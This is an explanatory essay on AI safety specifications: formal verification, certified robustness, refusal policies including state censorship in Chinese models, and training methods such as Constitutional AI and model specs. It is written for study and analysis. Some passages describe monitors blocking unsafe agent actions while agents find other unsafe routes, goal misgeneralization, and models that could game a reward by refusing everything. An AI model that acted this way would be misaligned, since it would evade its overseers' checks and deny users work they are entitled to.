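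People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the guarantee to hold for all of it. At a railway crossing, this includes driving around the gate. An engineer could still prove that the gate comes down in time, but not that every driver survives, so someone has to decide which claim the town needs.

An appendix to the paper restates the framework in symbols:

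- A policy π gives the probabilities of the system's next action after any history of observations and actions.
- A world model *m* gives, for each state of the world and each action, a set of probability distributions over what happens next.
- A specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a number from 0 to 1.
- A verifier V computes or estimates ψ(π, *m*).

The system is guaranteed safe if V(π, *m*) lies in "some permissible set". For the gate, ψ could be the probability of a year without a collision, and the permissible set could be all probabilities of at least 0.999999.

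These symbols put no further restriction on ψ. It could just as well be the probability of at least one collision, which a verifier that can compute the chance of a safe year can find by subtracting from 1. The main text's requirement about society's criteria for acceptable risk has no counterpart in the formal definition, so at this step the framework leaves the choice of values to somebody else. Somebody must also choose the permissible set, since a town might have to decide between a crossing with a 0.999999 probability of a safe year and a safer one at ten times the price.

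Dalrymple and colleagues describe one form such a decision could take. A *societal risk curve* sets how often accidents of each size may happen. For example, a government might accept one death at the crossing every ten years, but a crash that kills fifty people only once every ten thousand years. Dalrymple and colleagues concentrate on the technical work, but they fairly point out that regulators and outsiders can read and challenge a written specification, which they can't easily do with training and evaluation methods that a company keeps secret.

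### How errors in the world model add up

A proof about a model carries over to the world only if the model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues work out a simple case. Suppose a system provably meets its specification for *n* steps according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then

P(the system meets its specification for *n* steps) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, the right-hand side is about 0.37. To raise it to 0.99 over the same 1,000 steps, the engineers would have to reduce ε to about 0.00001, or one error in 100,000 steps. Multiplying in this way assumes that the model's chance of failing at the next step is still at most ε if it has been right so far. The result is a lower bound because a wrong model doesn't always lead to a violation.

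The formula has terms for the model's error rate and the number of steps, but none for whether the specification is good. At the saboteur's crossing, the same 0.37 would be the minimum probability that the gate is up for every train during those thousand steps.

Operators can catch some errors in the world model while the system is running. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a monitor that switches to a trustworthy backup if it finds signs that the model is inaccurate. At the crossing, it would detect the 12-second express, which is impossible under the model. It would not detect a bad specification in the same way, because when the saboteur's gate rises on time in front of a train, every reading matches the model's predictions.

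### From no specification to everything people want

The framework orders specifications into eight levels. The right-hand column of this table adds a decision someone has to make at each level.

| Level | Specification | What somebody has to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | Whether to run the system without one |
| 1 | Human judges go by intuition and preference | Who the judges are |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which an opaque AI system interprets | The rules, and whether to trust the interpretation |
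| 3 | Handwritten formal rules for a few tractable properties | Which properties |
| 4 | Formal logic, with neural networks that recognise human concepts | The rules, and what counts as an instance of each concept |
| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | What the auditors should accept |
| 6 | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety | How to trade one kind of safety against another |
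| 7 | A complete encoding of all that humans might want, in all contexts | Whose wants prevail when they conflict |

A higher level covers more, but its values are not necessarily better. A town might agree unanimously on a Level 3 rule that no car and train may occupy the crossing together. A comprehensive rule at Level 6 would have to weigh drivers' time against small risks to passengers, and the same town could argue about that for years. At Level 7, "all things that humans might want" includes both a commuter's wish to have the gate up and a neighbour's wish to have the road closed, and encoding both wishes does not by itself determine what the gate should do.

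Dalrymple and colleagues expect to start with simpler specifications. Engineers already routinely write them for controllers and conventional software, they note, but the task gets harder as a system's work becomes more open-ended. For example, a chatbot might be required never to give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so verifying this rule requires a very detailed world model. Requiring the chatbot never to give advice it *believes* to be harmful avoids that problem, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs.

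### Badly written rules and bad rules

The engineers forgot to include in the railway gate's specification that cars have to get across. A gate that never opens therefore satisfies the specification, because it is always down when a train is on the crossing.

Suppose instead that the mayor wants less traffic past the mayoral residence and orders a rule that the gate stay down from seven to nine every morning, whether or not a train is due. This rule does what the mayor intended, so it has no bug. The same is true of an ambulance company's revenue rule when the owners want revenue.

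In *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, a post on designing languages for verified software, Fedorin (2026) calls a specification's fidelity to its purpose "entirely separate" from a program's adherence to the specification. The permanently closed gate adheres to its specification, but that specification is not faithful to its purpose. The mayor's rule passes both tests, since it is faithful to its purpose and the gate adheres to it.

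AI often writes rules badly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safety rules for agents built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Such an agent plans a finite list of actions, such as database queries or payments. To check the plan, researchers write a safety rule in a *temporal logic*, which has symbols for ideas such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

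Suppose a clinic wants its agent to identify a user before it opens any medical records. A language model might translate the requirement as

F(identify) ∧ F(open)

where F means "at some point" and ∧ means "and". The formula is grammatical and mentions both actions, but a plan that opens the records first and asks for identification afterwards satisfies it. A correct translation is

¬open W identify

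where ¬ means "not" and W means that the left side holds unless and until the right side happens. A checker that has only the faulty formula will approve the leaky plan and produce a valid proof.

Dantas and colleagues report that language models usually get the grammar right but often get the meaning wrong. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a standard language for planning problems were semantically correct, so the checker usually received the wrong problem. The review covers work its searches found by the end of May 2026, and newer models may well translate better.

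Even a correct rule for single actions may not produce a safe result for the whole task. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues give the lowest certainty rating to seven of the review's nine main claims, each of which rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

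### What a checker cannot settle

A correct formula may still be too hard to check. Checking the gate took one sum, but a neural network can have far more cases than any computer could go through. In many networks, each unit passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Once the pattern of zeros is fixed, the network is a linear function, which is easy to check. But 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, which is about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

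Großmann cites a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so every known method can become impractically slow in the worst case. Großmann also cites a 2026 result by Agarwal that no algorithm can correctly decide in every case whether a system that can run any computation has a given non-trivial alignment property. Großmann concludes that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment in open-ended use, but grants that narrow, well-specified systems may avoid the worst cases.

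*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) explains the obstacle with a gatekeeper who reads programs and decides which may run, under the rule that a program must never open a safe. The gatekeeper wants a rulebook that certifies every safe program and no unsafe one, with evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

A program could run some other computation first and open the safe only if that computation finishes. Such a program is safe exactly when the computation never finishes. If the rulebook could certify every safe program, the gatekeeper could find out whether any computation finishes by running it and searching for a certificate at the same time. Either the computation would finish or the gatekeeper would find a certificate showing that it never does. But Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine whether a computation finishes in every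 case, so the rulebook can't exist.

Violations are easier to confirm than compliance. If a program opens the safe after 4,000 steps, anybody can confirm this by running it for that long, but a thousand steps without opening the safe do not show that the next step won't open it. One of Pérez-Acle's programs searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program passed tests of up to a million steps, but certifying that it never opens the safe would amount to proving the conjecture.

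This theorem is less discouraging for safety than it may seem. It describes the worst case, and simulations with 2.2 million random programs showed that ordinary programs seldom cause the problem it describes. A gatekeeper can also refuse any program that arrives without a proof, though some safe programs will then never run, which makes the system less useful. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, instead uses a related proof, based on Kurt Gödel's logic, to support continuous monitoring and updating of AI security.

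The results hold whether or not the rule is good. Pérez-Acle allows any division of programs into permitted and forbidden, as long as it is based only on their observable behaviour. If "never open the safe" were replaced with "never sound the fire alarm", the gatekeeper would have the same difficulty.

### When proofs become cheap

Verification used to be too expensive for most software, but AI is quickly changing that. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reports that researchers at the AI company Anthropic, working with the verification company Theorem, used the model Claude to prove security properties of 123 widely available software libraries. The proofs average nearly 1.5 million lines per library, far more than anyone will read.

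Nobody has to read an AI's proof to trust it, because checking a proof is mechanical even when finding it is very hard. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker. People therefore need to trust the checker, not the AI. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) quotes the principle behind a recent ARIA funding call: "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". One project under that call, Keystone, aims to prove that software for running language models keeps different customers' queries separate on shared hardware.

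People still have to read the specification. If a project spends £100,000 on proofs and £10,000 on its specification, the specification accounts for about 9% of the total. If AI cuts the proof cost to £1,000, that share rises to about 91%. Ammann writes that as verification grows, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a LessWrong essay, similarly argues that a correctness proof links the software to its specification but gives no assurance about the link between the specification and the world.

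AI can also help people write specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to criticise a draft or to find cases in which two drafts disagree. Suppose a second draft keeps the original rule for the gate but also requires it to open within a minute of the train leaving. An AI system would quickly find that a permanently closed gate satisfies only the original. The town would learn that it had to choose a maximum wait. It would still have to decide between thirty seconds and three minutes, depending on how much risk and delay its people will accept.

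ARIA has changed its Safeguarded AI programme as AI has improved. The £59 million programme has been running since mid-2024, originally under Dalrymple. It set out to show that advanced AI could work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verifying gatekeepers. By November 2025, it had dropped a planned strand of machine-learning research. ARIA (2025) explained that many of the abilities this research was meant to develop would probably arrive soon anyway.

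Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million into its tools for modelling and proof. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it also cancelled a planned funding call for applications that combine software with physical systems, and is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. The change also moves the programme towards less contentious specifications, since far fewer people would oppose a rule against leaking passwords than a rule for rationing electricity during a shortage. The programme is due to end in 2027.

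Part of the programme does address the choice of specification. ARIA funded six teams, from fields including economics, law and philosophy, to study how specifications and verification could fit with society's values. Ammann acknowledges that specifications reflect choices about acceptable risk and competing preferences. The aim is for specifications to reflect something "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection".

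### Is harm easier to agree on?

A defender of safety specifications can reply that such specifications don't require a full theory of value. People with very different ideas of a good life can agree that an AI system must not release a plague. Suppose three councillors rank the possible outcomes at the crossing. One cares most about short queues, another about quiet and the third about cost, but all three rank a collision last. They can adopt "no collisions" unanimously without settling their other disagreements.

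This is a good argument for narrow prohibitions. Dalrymple and colleagues give examples that need no complicated specification, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesizer that cannot make certain pathogens. They also consider conservative rules, which forbid more than necessary and so avoid some arguments about borderline cases. The substitution check still applies, because a verifier would enforce a ban on making vaccines just as strictly. But outsiders can easily inspect a short list of banned pathogens, and most people who did would probably endorse it.

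Agreement gets harder once a system also has to be useful. The permanently closed gate satisfies "no collisions", so to rule it out, the three councillors have to agree on how much risk to accept for how much traffic. The paper's fuller example, DNA screening, raises the same problem. Its specification rejects sequences that somebody could use to make pathogens and accepts those that could benefit human health. Some sequences will fit both descriptions, because vaccine researchers may need parts of the virus they are working against. The screening system is supposed to keep the risk below a "conservatively specified bound", and whoever sets the bound decides how much medical research to give up for safety.

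Another example in the paper is an AI system that designs ways to stabilise the climate without damaging the ecosystem. Farmers in a cold country and islanders threatened by rising seas may want the climate stabilised at different temperatures.

People also disagree about what harm is. Dalrymple and colleagues call it a vague term with controversial borderline cases. They add that a measurable stand-in for harm may match people's judgements in normal conditions but stop matching them when a powerful system optimises for it. RESI, a new institute whose founders include the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, aims to give AI safety the kind of precise definitions that transformed cryptography. Such definitions would make proofs possible, but many people could still reject a precise definition of harm.

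Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition of harm as a starting point. Each outcome has a utility from 0 to 1, and a *default utility* represents what is normal or expected in the situation. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome with a utility below the default and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose an ambulance is waiting at the crossing between two trains, and the controller keeps the gate down although there is time to raise it. The patient's outcome has a utility of 0.6, but it would have been 0.9 if the gate had opened. If the default utility is 0.8, the controller has harmed the patient, because 0.6 is below the default and a better alternative was available. If the default is 0.5, the controller has not harmed the patient, although the delay and its effect are the same.

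The definition treats the default as part of the model, so the modeller has to choose it. Setting it at what patients in the town usually get would favour places with bad services, where the usual outcome is poor and few delays would lead to anything worse. Somebody would have to decide what patients are entitled to before the default could be set at that level. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that applying the definition to a complex world would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge". A town that sets the default at 0.5 could still obtain a valid proof that keeping the gate down did this patient no harm.

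## Robustness to attack and to changed conditions

The proof for the railway gate covers every train that fits its model, but not the 12-second express. Research on *robustness* deals with inputs and conditions that designers did not expect, including inputs that someone has altered to cause a mistake. "Robust" can mean that a system's output stays the same when the input or the conditions change, or that its output stays correct.

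A hospital might sort its queue with a scanner that reads the urgency digit nurses write on each patient's form, from 1 (see at once) to 5 (can wait). If coffee splashes on a 3 and the scanner still reads 3, the reading is correct. But if a patient gets worse and a nurse changes a 5 to a 3 with a stroke of the pen, the reading should change too, and a scanner that still reads 5 is wrong.

Engineers tell these cases apart with a *label*, the answer a person has already attached to an example. Here the label is the digit the nurse meant to write, even if the patient should have been given a different one. If the hospital has told its nurses to write 1 for everyone with insurance, a robust scanner will read the 1 correctly even on a stained form and put insured patients first.

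The correct answer can also depend on conditions. After a bus crash, a hospital may decide to start with the patients it has the best chance of saving and leave some of the sickest until later. A program that ranks patients exactly as it did on a quiet day has kept its behaviour the same, but somebody has to decide whether the hospital still wants that behaviour. (A trained system may also work competently towards the wrong goal in a new setting, a failure that Großmann lists under the name *goal misgeneralization*.)

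### A certificate that the answer won't change

Attackers can often change an image classifier's answer by altering a photograph too slightly for people to notice. Many defences seemed to work until somebody tried a stronger attack. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) instead prove how large an alteration has to be before it can change the answer.

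Their method works with any classifier *f*. It adds random noise to every pixel of an image, has *f* classify the noisy copy, and repeats this many times. The *smoothed* classifier *g* gives whichever answer came up most often. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. If *f* gives its most common answer with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB, then *g* gives the same answer for every image closer to the original than

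R = (*s*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, on a scale where 1 is the full range of brightness. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction *p* of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With *s* = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

An attacker could change one pixel by just under 64% of the full range, or a hundred pixels by just under 6.4% each, and *g* would still give the same answer.

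The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, A and B. If an attacker moves the image by a distance *d*, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Nobody knows how *f* classifies the copies in their new positions, only that it assigned at least a fraction pA of the original cloud to class A. So Cohen and colleagues look for the worst *f* that fits this fact. It turns out to be one whose boundary between the classes is flat and at right angles to the attacker's move, because then the move carries as many copies as possible out of class A. With this *f*, the fraction in class A after the move is

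Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − *d*/*s*)

where Φ turns a point on the bell curve back into a fraction. With the same numbers, a move of 0.3 leaves 75% of the copies in class A, and a move of 0.64 leaves 50%. Any other *f* keeps at least as many, so the majority can't change before 0.64.

For a neural network, engineers have to estimate the probabilities from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and limited the chance of certifying too large a radius to 0.1%.

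The derivation doesn't depend on what the picture shows, and the theorem requires no assumptions about *f*. A classifier that answers "dog" to every picture is robust to alterations of any size. Suppose *f* classifies 90% of the noisy copies of a cat photograph as "dog" and 10% as "cat". R is still 0.64, so the certificate guarantees that no alteration smaller than 0.64 will make *g* give the right answer.

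A separate measure, *certified accuracy*, is the share of test images that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies out to a chosen distance. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, one smoothed classifier correctly labelled about 67% of unaltered images and had a certified accuracy of 49% at a distance of 0.5. Both figures depend on the labels supplied with the photographs. If someone swapped "cat" and "dog" throughout the training and test labels, a classifier that learned the swapped labels equally well would score just as well.

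### When the right answer changes

A certificate of this kind is useful only if the right answer stays the same over the certified distance. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They distinguished two errors, using an idea from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). Write *f*(*x*) for the classifier's answer to an image *x*, O(*x*) for the answer people would give, and *x*\* for the altered image:

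- Too sensitive: *f*(*x*\*) ≠ *f*(*x*), although O(*x*\*) = O(*x*)
- Too invariant: *f*(*x*\*) = *f*(*x*), although O(*x*\*) ≠ O(*x*)

The researchers used an algorithm to alter 100 digits, changing no pixel by more than 0.4 of the range from black to white, and altered others by hand within the same limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit, as they did for 37% of the algorithm's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

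The team then tried these images on a classifier that other researchers had certified. According to its proof, the classifier would correctly label at least 87% of the standard test images under any alteration up to that limit. On the algorithm's 100 images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues found no error in the mathematics, but the proof assumed that the original label was still correct for every image within the limit, including images of a 3 that now looked like a 5.

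Classifiers trained to withstand larger alterations agreed with people less often on the images whose digit had changed.

A smaller limit doesn't solve the problem. A short stroke can turn a 3 into a 5, while a faint smear over the background leaves it a 3 but is a larger change by the same measure. A classifier that ignores only changes smaller than the stroke may be fooled by the smear, and one that ignores all changes up to the size of the smear will miss the stroke. An ideal measure would always place two 3s closer together than a 3 and a 5. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as the original task, because anyone who had it could classify a new image by finding the nearest labelled one. People's judgement of which changes matter has to come from outside the robustness theorem.

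Later work found the same problem elsewhere. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, studied networks that classify the members of a graph, such as people linked by friendships. They generated artificial graphs for which they could calculate the most likely class, and every network they tested kept its answer after that class had changed. They call this *over-robustness*, and they reduced it without losing accuracy by letting the networks use the known labels of other members. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) describes language models as "fickle" or "obstinate" and offers a training method that makes them more resistant to both errors. For images, *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports no known method that reduced one error without weakening protection against the other.

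The problem also affects how researchers measure progress. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) built a record-setting classifier for small colour photographs. It classified 73.7% of 10,000 images correctly under a standard attack. They judged that 727 of the 2,629 images it got wrong no longer fitted their labels. Without those 727, the score rose to 79.5%. They estimated that people would get about 90% of the full set right, though their human judges were only three members of the team.

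Newer certificates cover changes that are more meaningful than small pixel differences. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers changes in colour, style, texture and background, but it still certifies that the prediction stays the same. Somebody has to decide that a change of background should make no difference. That is reasonable for a photograph of a dumpling, but less so for one of a person holding a knife, because the background may show whether the person is in a kitchen or a bank.

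### Refusals that hold under pressure

People disagree much more about which requests a chatbot should refuse than about whether a digit is a 3. A *refusal policy* divides requests into those a model should decline and those it should answer. Robust refusal means the model keeps declining the forbidden ones when users reword them, switch languages or keep pushing. The policy serves as the standard of correctness, as the label does for digits, and a developer or a government may have written it.

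*Safety for Whom?* (2026) shows how easily the same method can be used to enforce a different policy. It takes a form of training that developers use to make models refuse harmful requests and applies it to political persuasion, while acknowledging that political content is not always harmful. The tests measure whether the model refuses political requests it has not seen before, whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones, and whether it can tell apart closely matched pairs. A company that doesn't want its chatbot to write campaign propaganda could use those tests, and so could a ruling party that wanted to silence its opponents, if it sorted the examples differently.

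Besides the refusal lists described earlier, Ball and Hackemann found reports of the same overlap at three stages of building and running a model:

| Stage | Ordinary use | Reported political use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing training data | Remove adult websites | Remove text that violates "core socialist values" |
| Training the model's responses | Follow written ethical guidelines | Follow the political philosophy of China's leader, Xi Jinping (planned) |
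| Checking finished answers | Block unsafe content | Replace an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal |

In China, part of this process is a national standard. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) lists 31 kinds of risk. It suggests that developers build a bank of test questions, train the model on examples that cover the risks, and test again after each update. At least 90% of sampled outputs must contain none of these risks. The model must refuse questions that obviously invite "illegal and unhealthy" content and answer all others. An engineer could follow the same steps with a list of only weapons and fraud, or only the names of dissidents.

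Models from China refuse more political questions than Western models. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused between 30% and 60% of the time and the Western ones between 0% and 3%, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, a summary by the Central European research institute CEIAS. The gap was smaller for less sensitive questions, so general caution can't fully explain it.

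Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, isolated the political part of the difference by changing one feature of a request at a time. They tested ten models and found that the Chinese ones were much more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. Refusal depended more on whether the request would help people organise than on whether it opposed the government. Requests for help mobilising people drew more refusals even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research on Chinese censorship similarly found that censors often tolerate criticism but suppress posts that could lead people to organise.

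None of these refusal rates measures robustness. Liu and colleagues found that the models that refused most often were not the hardest to get around. A strict refusal policy can therefore be easy to get around, and a narrow one can be difficult.

A model can also carry out a political policy without refusing anything. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that tend to trigger censorship in R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and tried them on the company's V3 model. V3 refused only 48, but it answered 1,296 others with stock praise of China that didn't properly address the question. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) followed one family of models through three generations. Refusals fell from 25% to zero, while the answers reached the maximum score for following the Communist Party's version of events. An auditor who counted only refusals would have concluded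 that censorship had ended. A single AI judge gave the scores, so they are better for comparing models than for measuring any one of them.

It is harder to show that alignment training caused all of this. Liu and colleagues point out that Chinese and American models also differ in their data and design. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) found that commercial models give more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese, and linked this to state media in the training data. Some of the slant may therefore be there before a developer trains the model to refuse anything. The regulator's requirements are better evidence than the models' answers that officials mean to use these methods for censorship.

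Developers elsewhere also train political norms into models. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after alignment training. The training left the model's internal representation of partisan differences in place but largely stopped it from affecting the answers, so the model appeared neutral. Neutrality is also a norm that somebody chose, even if many users would prefer a neutral chatbot to a partisan one.

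### When robustness makes things worse

A policy does little good if anyone can get around it. For example, a rule against helping people make nerve gas offers little protection if it fails on the third attempt. Ball and Hackemann accept this and do not want alignment research to stop. They mention criminals and terrorists who could use unprotected models, and they expect the danger to grow as AI systems act with less supervision.

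The people who try hardest to get around a rule about nerve gas are the ones it most needs to stop, but those who try hardest to get around a ban on discussing a massacre are likely to include historians, journalists and relatives of the dead. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that censorship can work by making information inconvenient to find, which deters most people even if a determined few get through. A ban on discussing the massacre therefore does much of its harm even when people can evade it, and making it robust shuts out those who were still getting through.

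Suppose one model has both bans. Each day, 10 people try to get around the ban on nerve gas and 1,000 try to get around the ban on the massacre. If the developer raises the share of attempts that fail from 60% to 90%, the model stops 3 more people from getting a recipe and 300 more from reading about the massacre. Let *a* be the good done by stopping one would-be poisoner and *b* the harm done by stopping one reader. The change in value is

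3*a* − 300*b*

so the extra robustness is worth having if *a* is more than 100 times *b*. Most people would probably accept that trade, since one successful poisoner could kill hundreds. They would do better still with a model that kept the first ban and dropped the second.

Whether a developer can change a model's political refusals without changing its safety refusals depends partly on how the model represents them. Frank compared the internal signals for politically sensitive requests and for dangerous ones on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The score was about 0.05 in models from three laboratories, which suggests that a developer could change the two kinds of refusal separately. In a fourth laboratory's model it was 0.93, so loosening the political rule might also weaken the safety rule.

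Ball and Hackemann also discuss the view, which they do not share, that ways around a model's restrictions are a kind of "freedom insurance", much as private networks let people get past internet censorship. Applied to every model, this policy would protect a poisoner's access as well as a historian's. The argument is more persuasive when a model's owner uses it mainly to hide information from the public, especially if people have no other model to use.

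Governments can censor AI without alignment methods by banning foreign models, as China has done, but a ban also deprives the country of whatever those models were useful for. A government that can rely on robust refusals can let people use a capable domestic model for their work and withhold only the answers it dislikes.

Ball and Hackemann want to preserve competition because people who can switch to another model lose less when one model has a bad policy. Switching may not always help, because companies that want to sell in a large, strict market may find it cheaper to apply that market's rules to everyone. Liu and colleagues add that a filter on a company's own servers affects only that company's service, whereas a refusal trained into published weights is present in every copy. A school in another country that downloads the model may get the ban on discussing the massacre along with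 the ban on nerve gas.

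## Training and supervising a model to follow what it was told

Chatbots learn most of their habits, including their refusals, in training. Developers increasingly base that training on a document describing how the model should behave. The document serves the same purpose as a formal specification, but it is written in ordinary language, and there is no mathematical proof that the model follows it.

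### How a document becomes behaviour

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the best-known method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They started with a model trained to be helpful, which would answer almost any request, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi. They showed the model its own answer and asked it to criticise that answer using a principle from a short list, the "constitution". The model might write that using somebody's wifi without permission invades their privacy and may be illegal. They then asked it to revise the answer to address the criticism. After several rounds, they trained a model on the final answers, so that it learned to give the corrected version straight away.

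The next stage used reinforcement learning. The trained model wrote two answers to each request, and an AI judge picked the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers used many such choices to train a *preference model*, which scores answers, and then trained the chatbot to earn high scores. The chatbot still learned to be helpful from people's comparisons of answers. But nobody labelled answers as harmful or harmless, so the only human guidance on harm was a set of 16 principles. Bai and colleagues wrote that they had chosen these in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and that a wider group should rework them.

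*Deliberative alignment*, which Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2024, suits models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It has four steps:

1. The model receives a request together with the relevant part of the company's safety policy, reasons about which rules apply, and answers.
2. Another model, which also has the policy, grades the results, and the researchers discard the poor ones.
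3. The researchers delete the policy from the requests and train the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules by itself.
4. In a round of reinforcement learning, a grader with access to the policy rewards answers that comply.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, put the usual recipe into symbols. Write S for the written rules, *x* for a request and *y* for the model's answer. A checker V(S, *x*, *y*) returns 1 if the answer complies with the rules and 0 if it doesn't. In their own version, the reward for an answer is

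- V(S, *x*, *y*) if the request is harmful
- V(S, *x*, *y*) × (1 − R) if the request is harmless, where R is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise

Without R, a model could earn full marks by refusing everything, much as the railway gate could satisfy its specification by never opening.

S is an input to this formula, and no part of the training scores S itself. If a mayor replaced S with a rule that every answer must flatter the mayor, V would return 1 for flattery and the model would learn to flatter. The concerns Zhang and colleagues used include weapons of mass harm, suicide, defamation, misuse of intellectual property and election misinformation. Hardly anyone would object to the weapons rule, but people argue in court about what counts as defamation.

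### Who writes the rules

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to handle situations that their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes a line calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach".

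The model is meant to follow the intent of several parties, so OpenAI ranks them in the Spec. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers who build products on the model can direct it within those boundaries, and users can direct it within whatever the developers allow. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version of the Spec with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged, with the document as the only source of instructions at the top level.

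OpenAI had explained its reasons for the arrangement in March, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It says that if it trained models to obey or disobey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it breaks the rules if it first asks the user to justify the business ethically.

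This restraint is a position on values. A public health official might want the model to mention lung cancer, while a libertarian might be pleased that it doesn't. OpenAI seems aware of this, since it also writes that "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in ethics, and that people therefore still have to guide such judgements. OpenAI's goals in the March essay include keeping its "license to operate", which matters more to the company than to most of its users.

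The October version also covers people who may not want what they ask for. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, a model that privately decides what somebody "really" wants is substituting its own judgement for theirs. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but the user decides whether to send it. The same approach applies to instructions from OpenAI.

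Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by contrast, traces most foreseeable cases of unsafe behaviour to models that have harmful values, know too little about themselves or their situation, or lack the wisdom to act well on what they value and know. Anthropic therefore generally prefers cultivating judgement to imposing rules, and keeps firm rules for cases such as those where a mistake would have severe consequences. It uses "good values" to mean genuine care and ethical motivation, together with the practical wisdom to apply them, rather than a fixed list of correct values.

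Amanda Askell, a philosopher and the document's primary author, explained the reason for this in an interview with Valentine (2026), *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*. People teach one another to be good, and she thinks it would be "kind of crazy" to skip that step with models. She also said that models currently need to be very responsive to human oversight.

OpenAI writes its Model Spec mainly for people, while Anthropic writes its constitution mainly for Claude. Several Claude models and many people inside and outside Anthropic contributed to the constitution, which is the final authority on what Anthropic wants Claude to be.

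The difference between the two companies affects where the substitution check applies. A model that only follows instructions will carry out a cruel one. A model that genuinely cares about others might refuse, so the check requires substituting a different constitution, not just a bad instruction. Anthropic has released its constitution for anyone to use for any purpose without permission. A warlord could legally copy it, change "care" to "loyalty" throughout, and train a model on the altered text by the same methods.

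### What a compliance score leaves out

In March 2026, OpenAI also published a test of how closely its models follow the Spec as it then stood. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 of the Spec's clauses. An AI grader, GPT-5 Thinking, receives the Spec, the conversation with the model's reply, and a short note on what compliance would mean in that case. It scores the reply from 1 to 7 five times, and the reply counts as compliant if the median score is 6 or 7.

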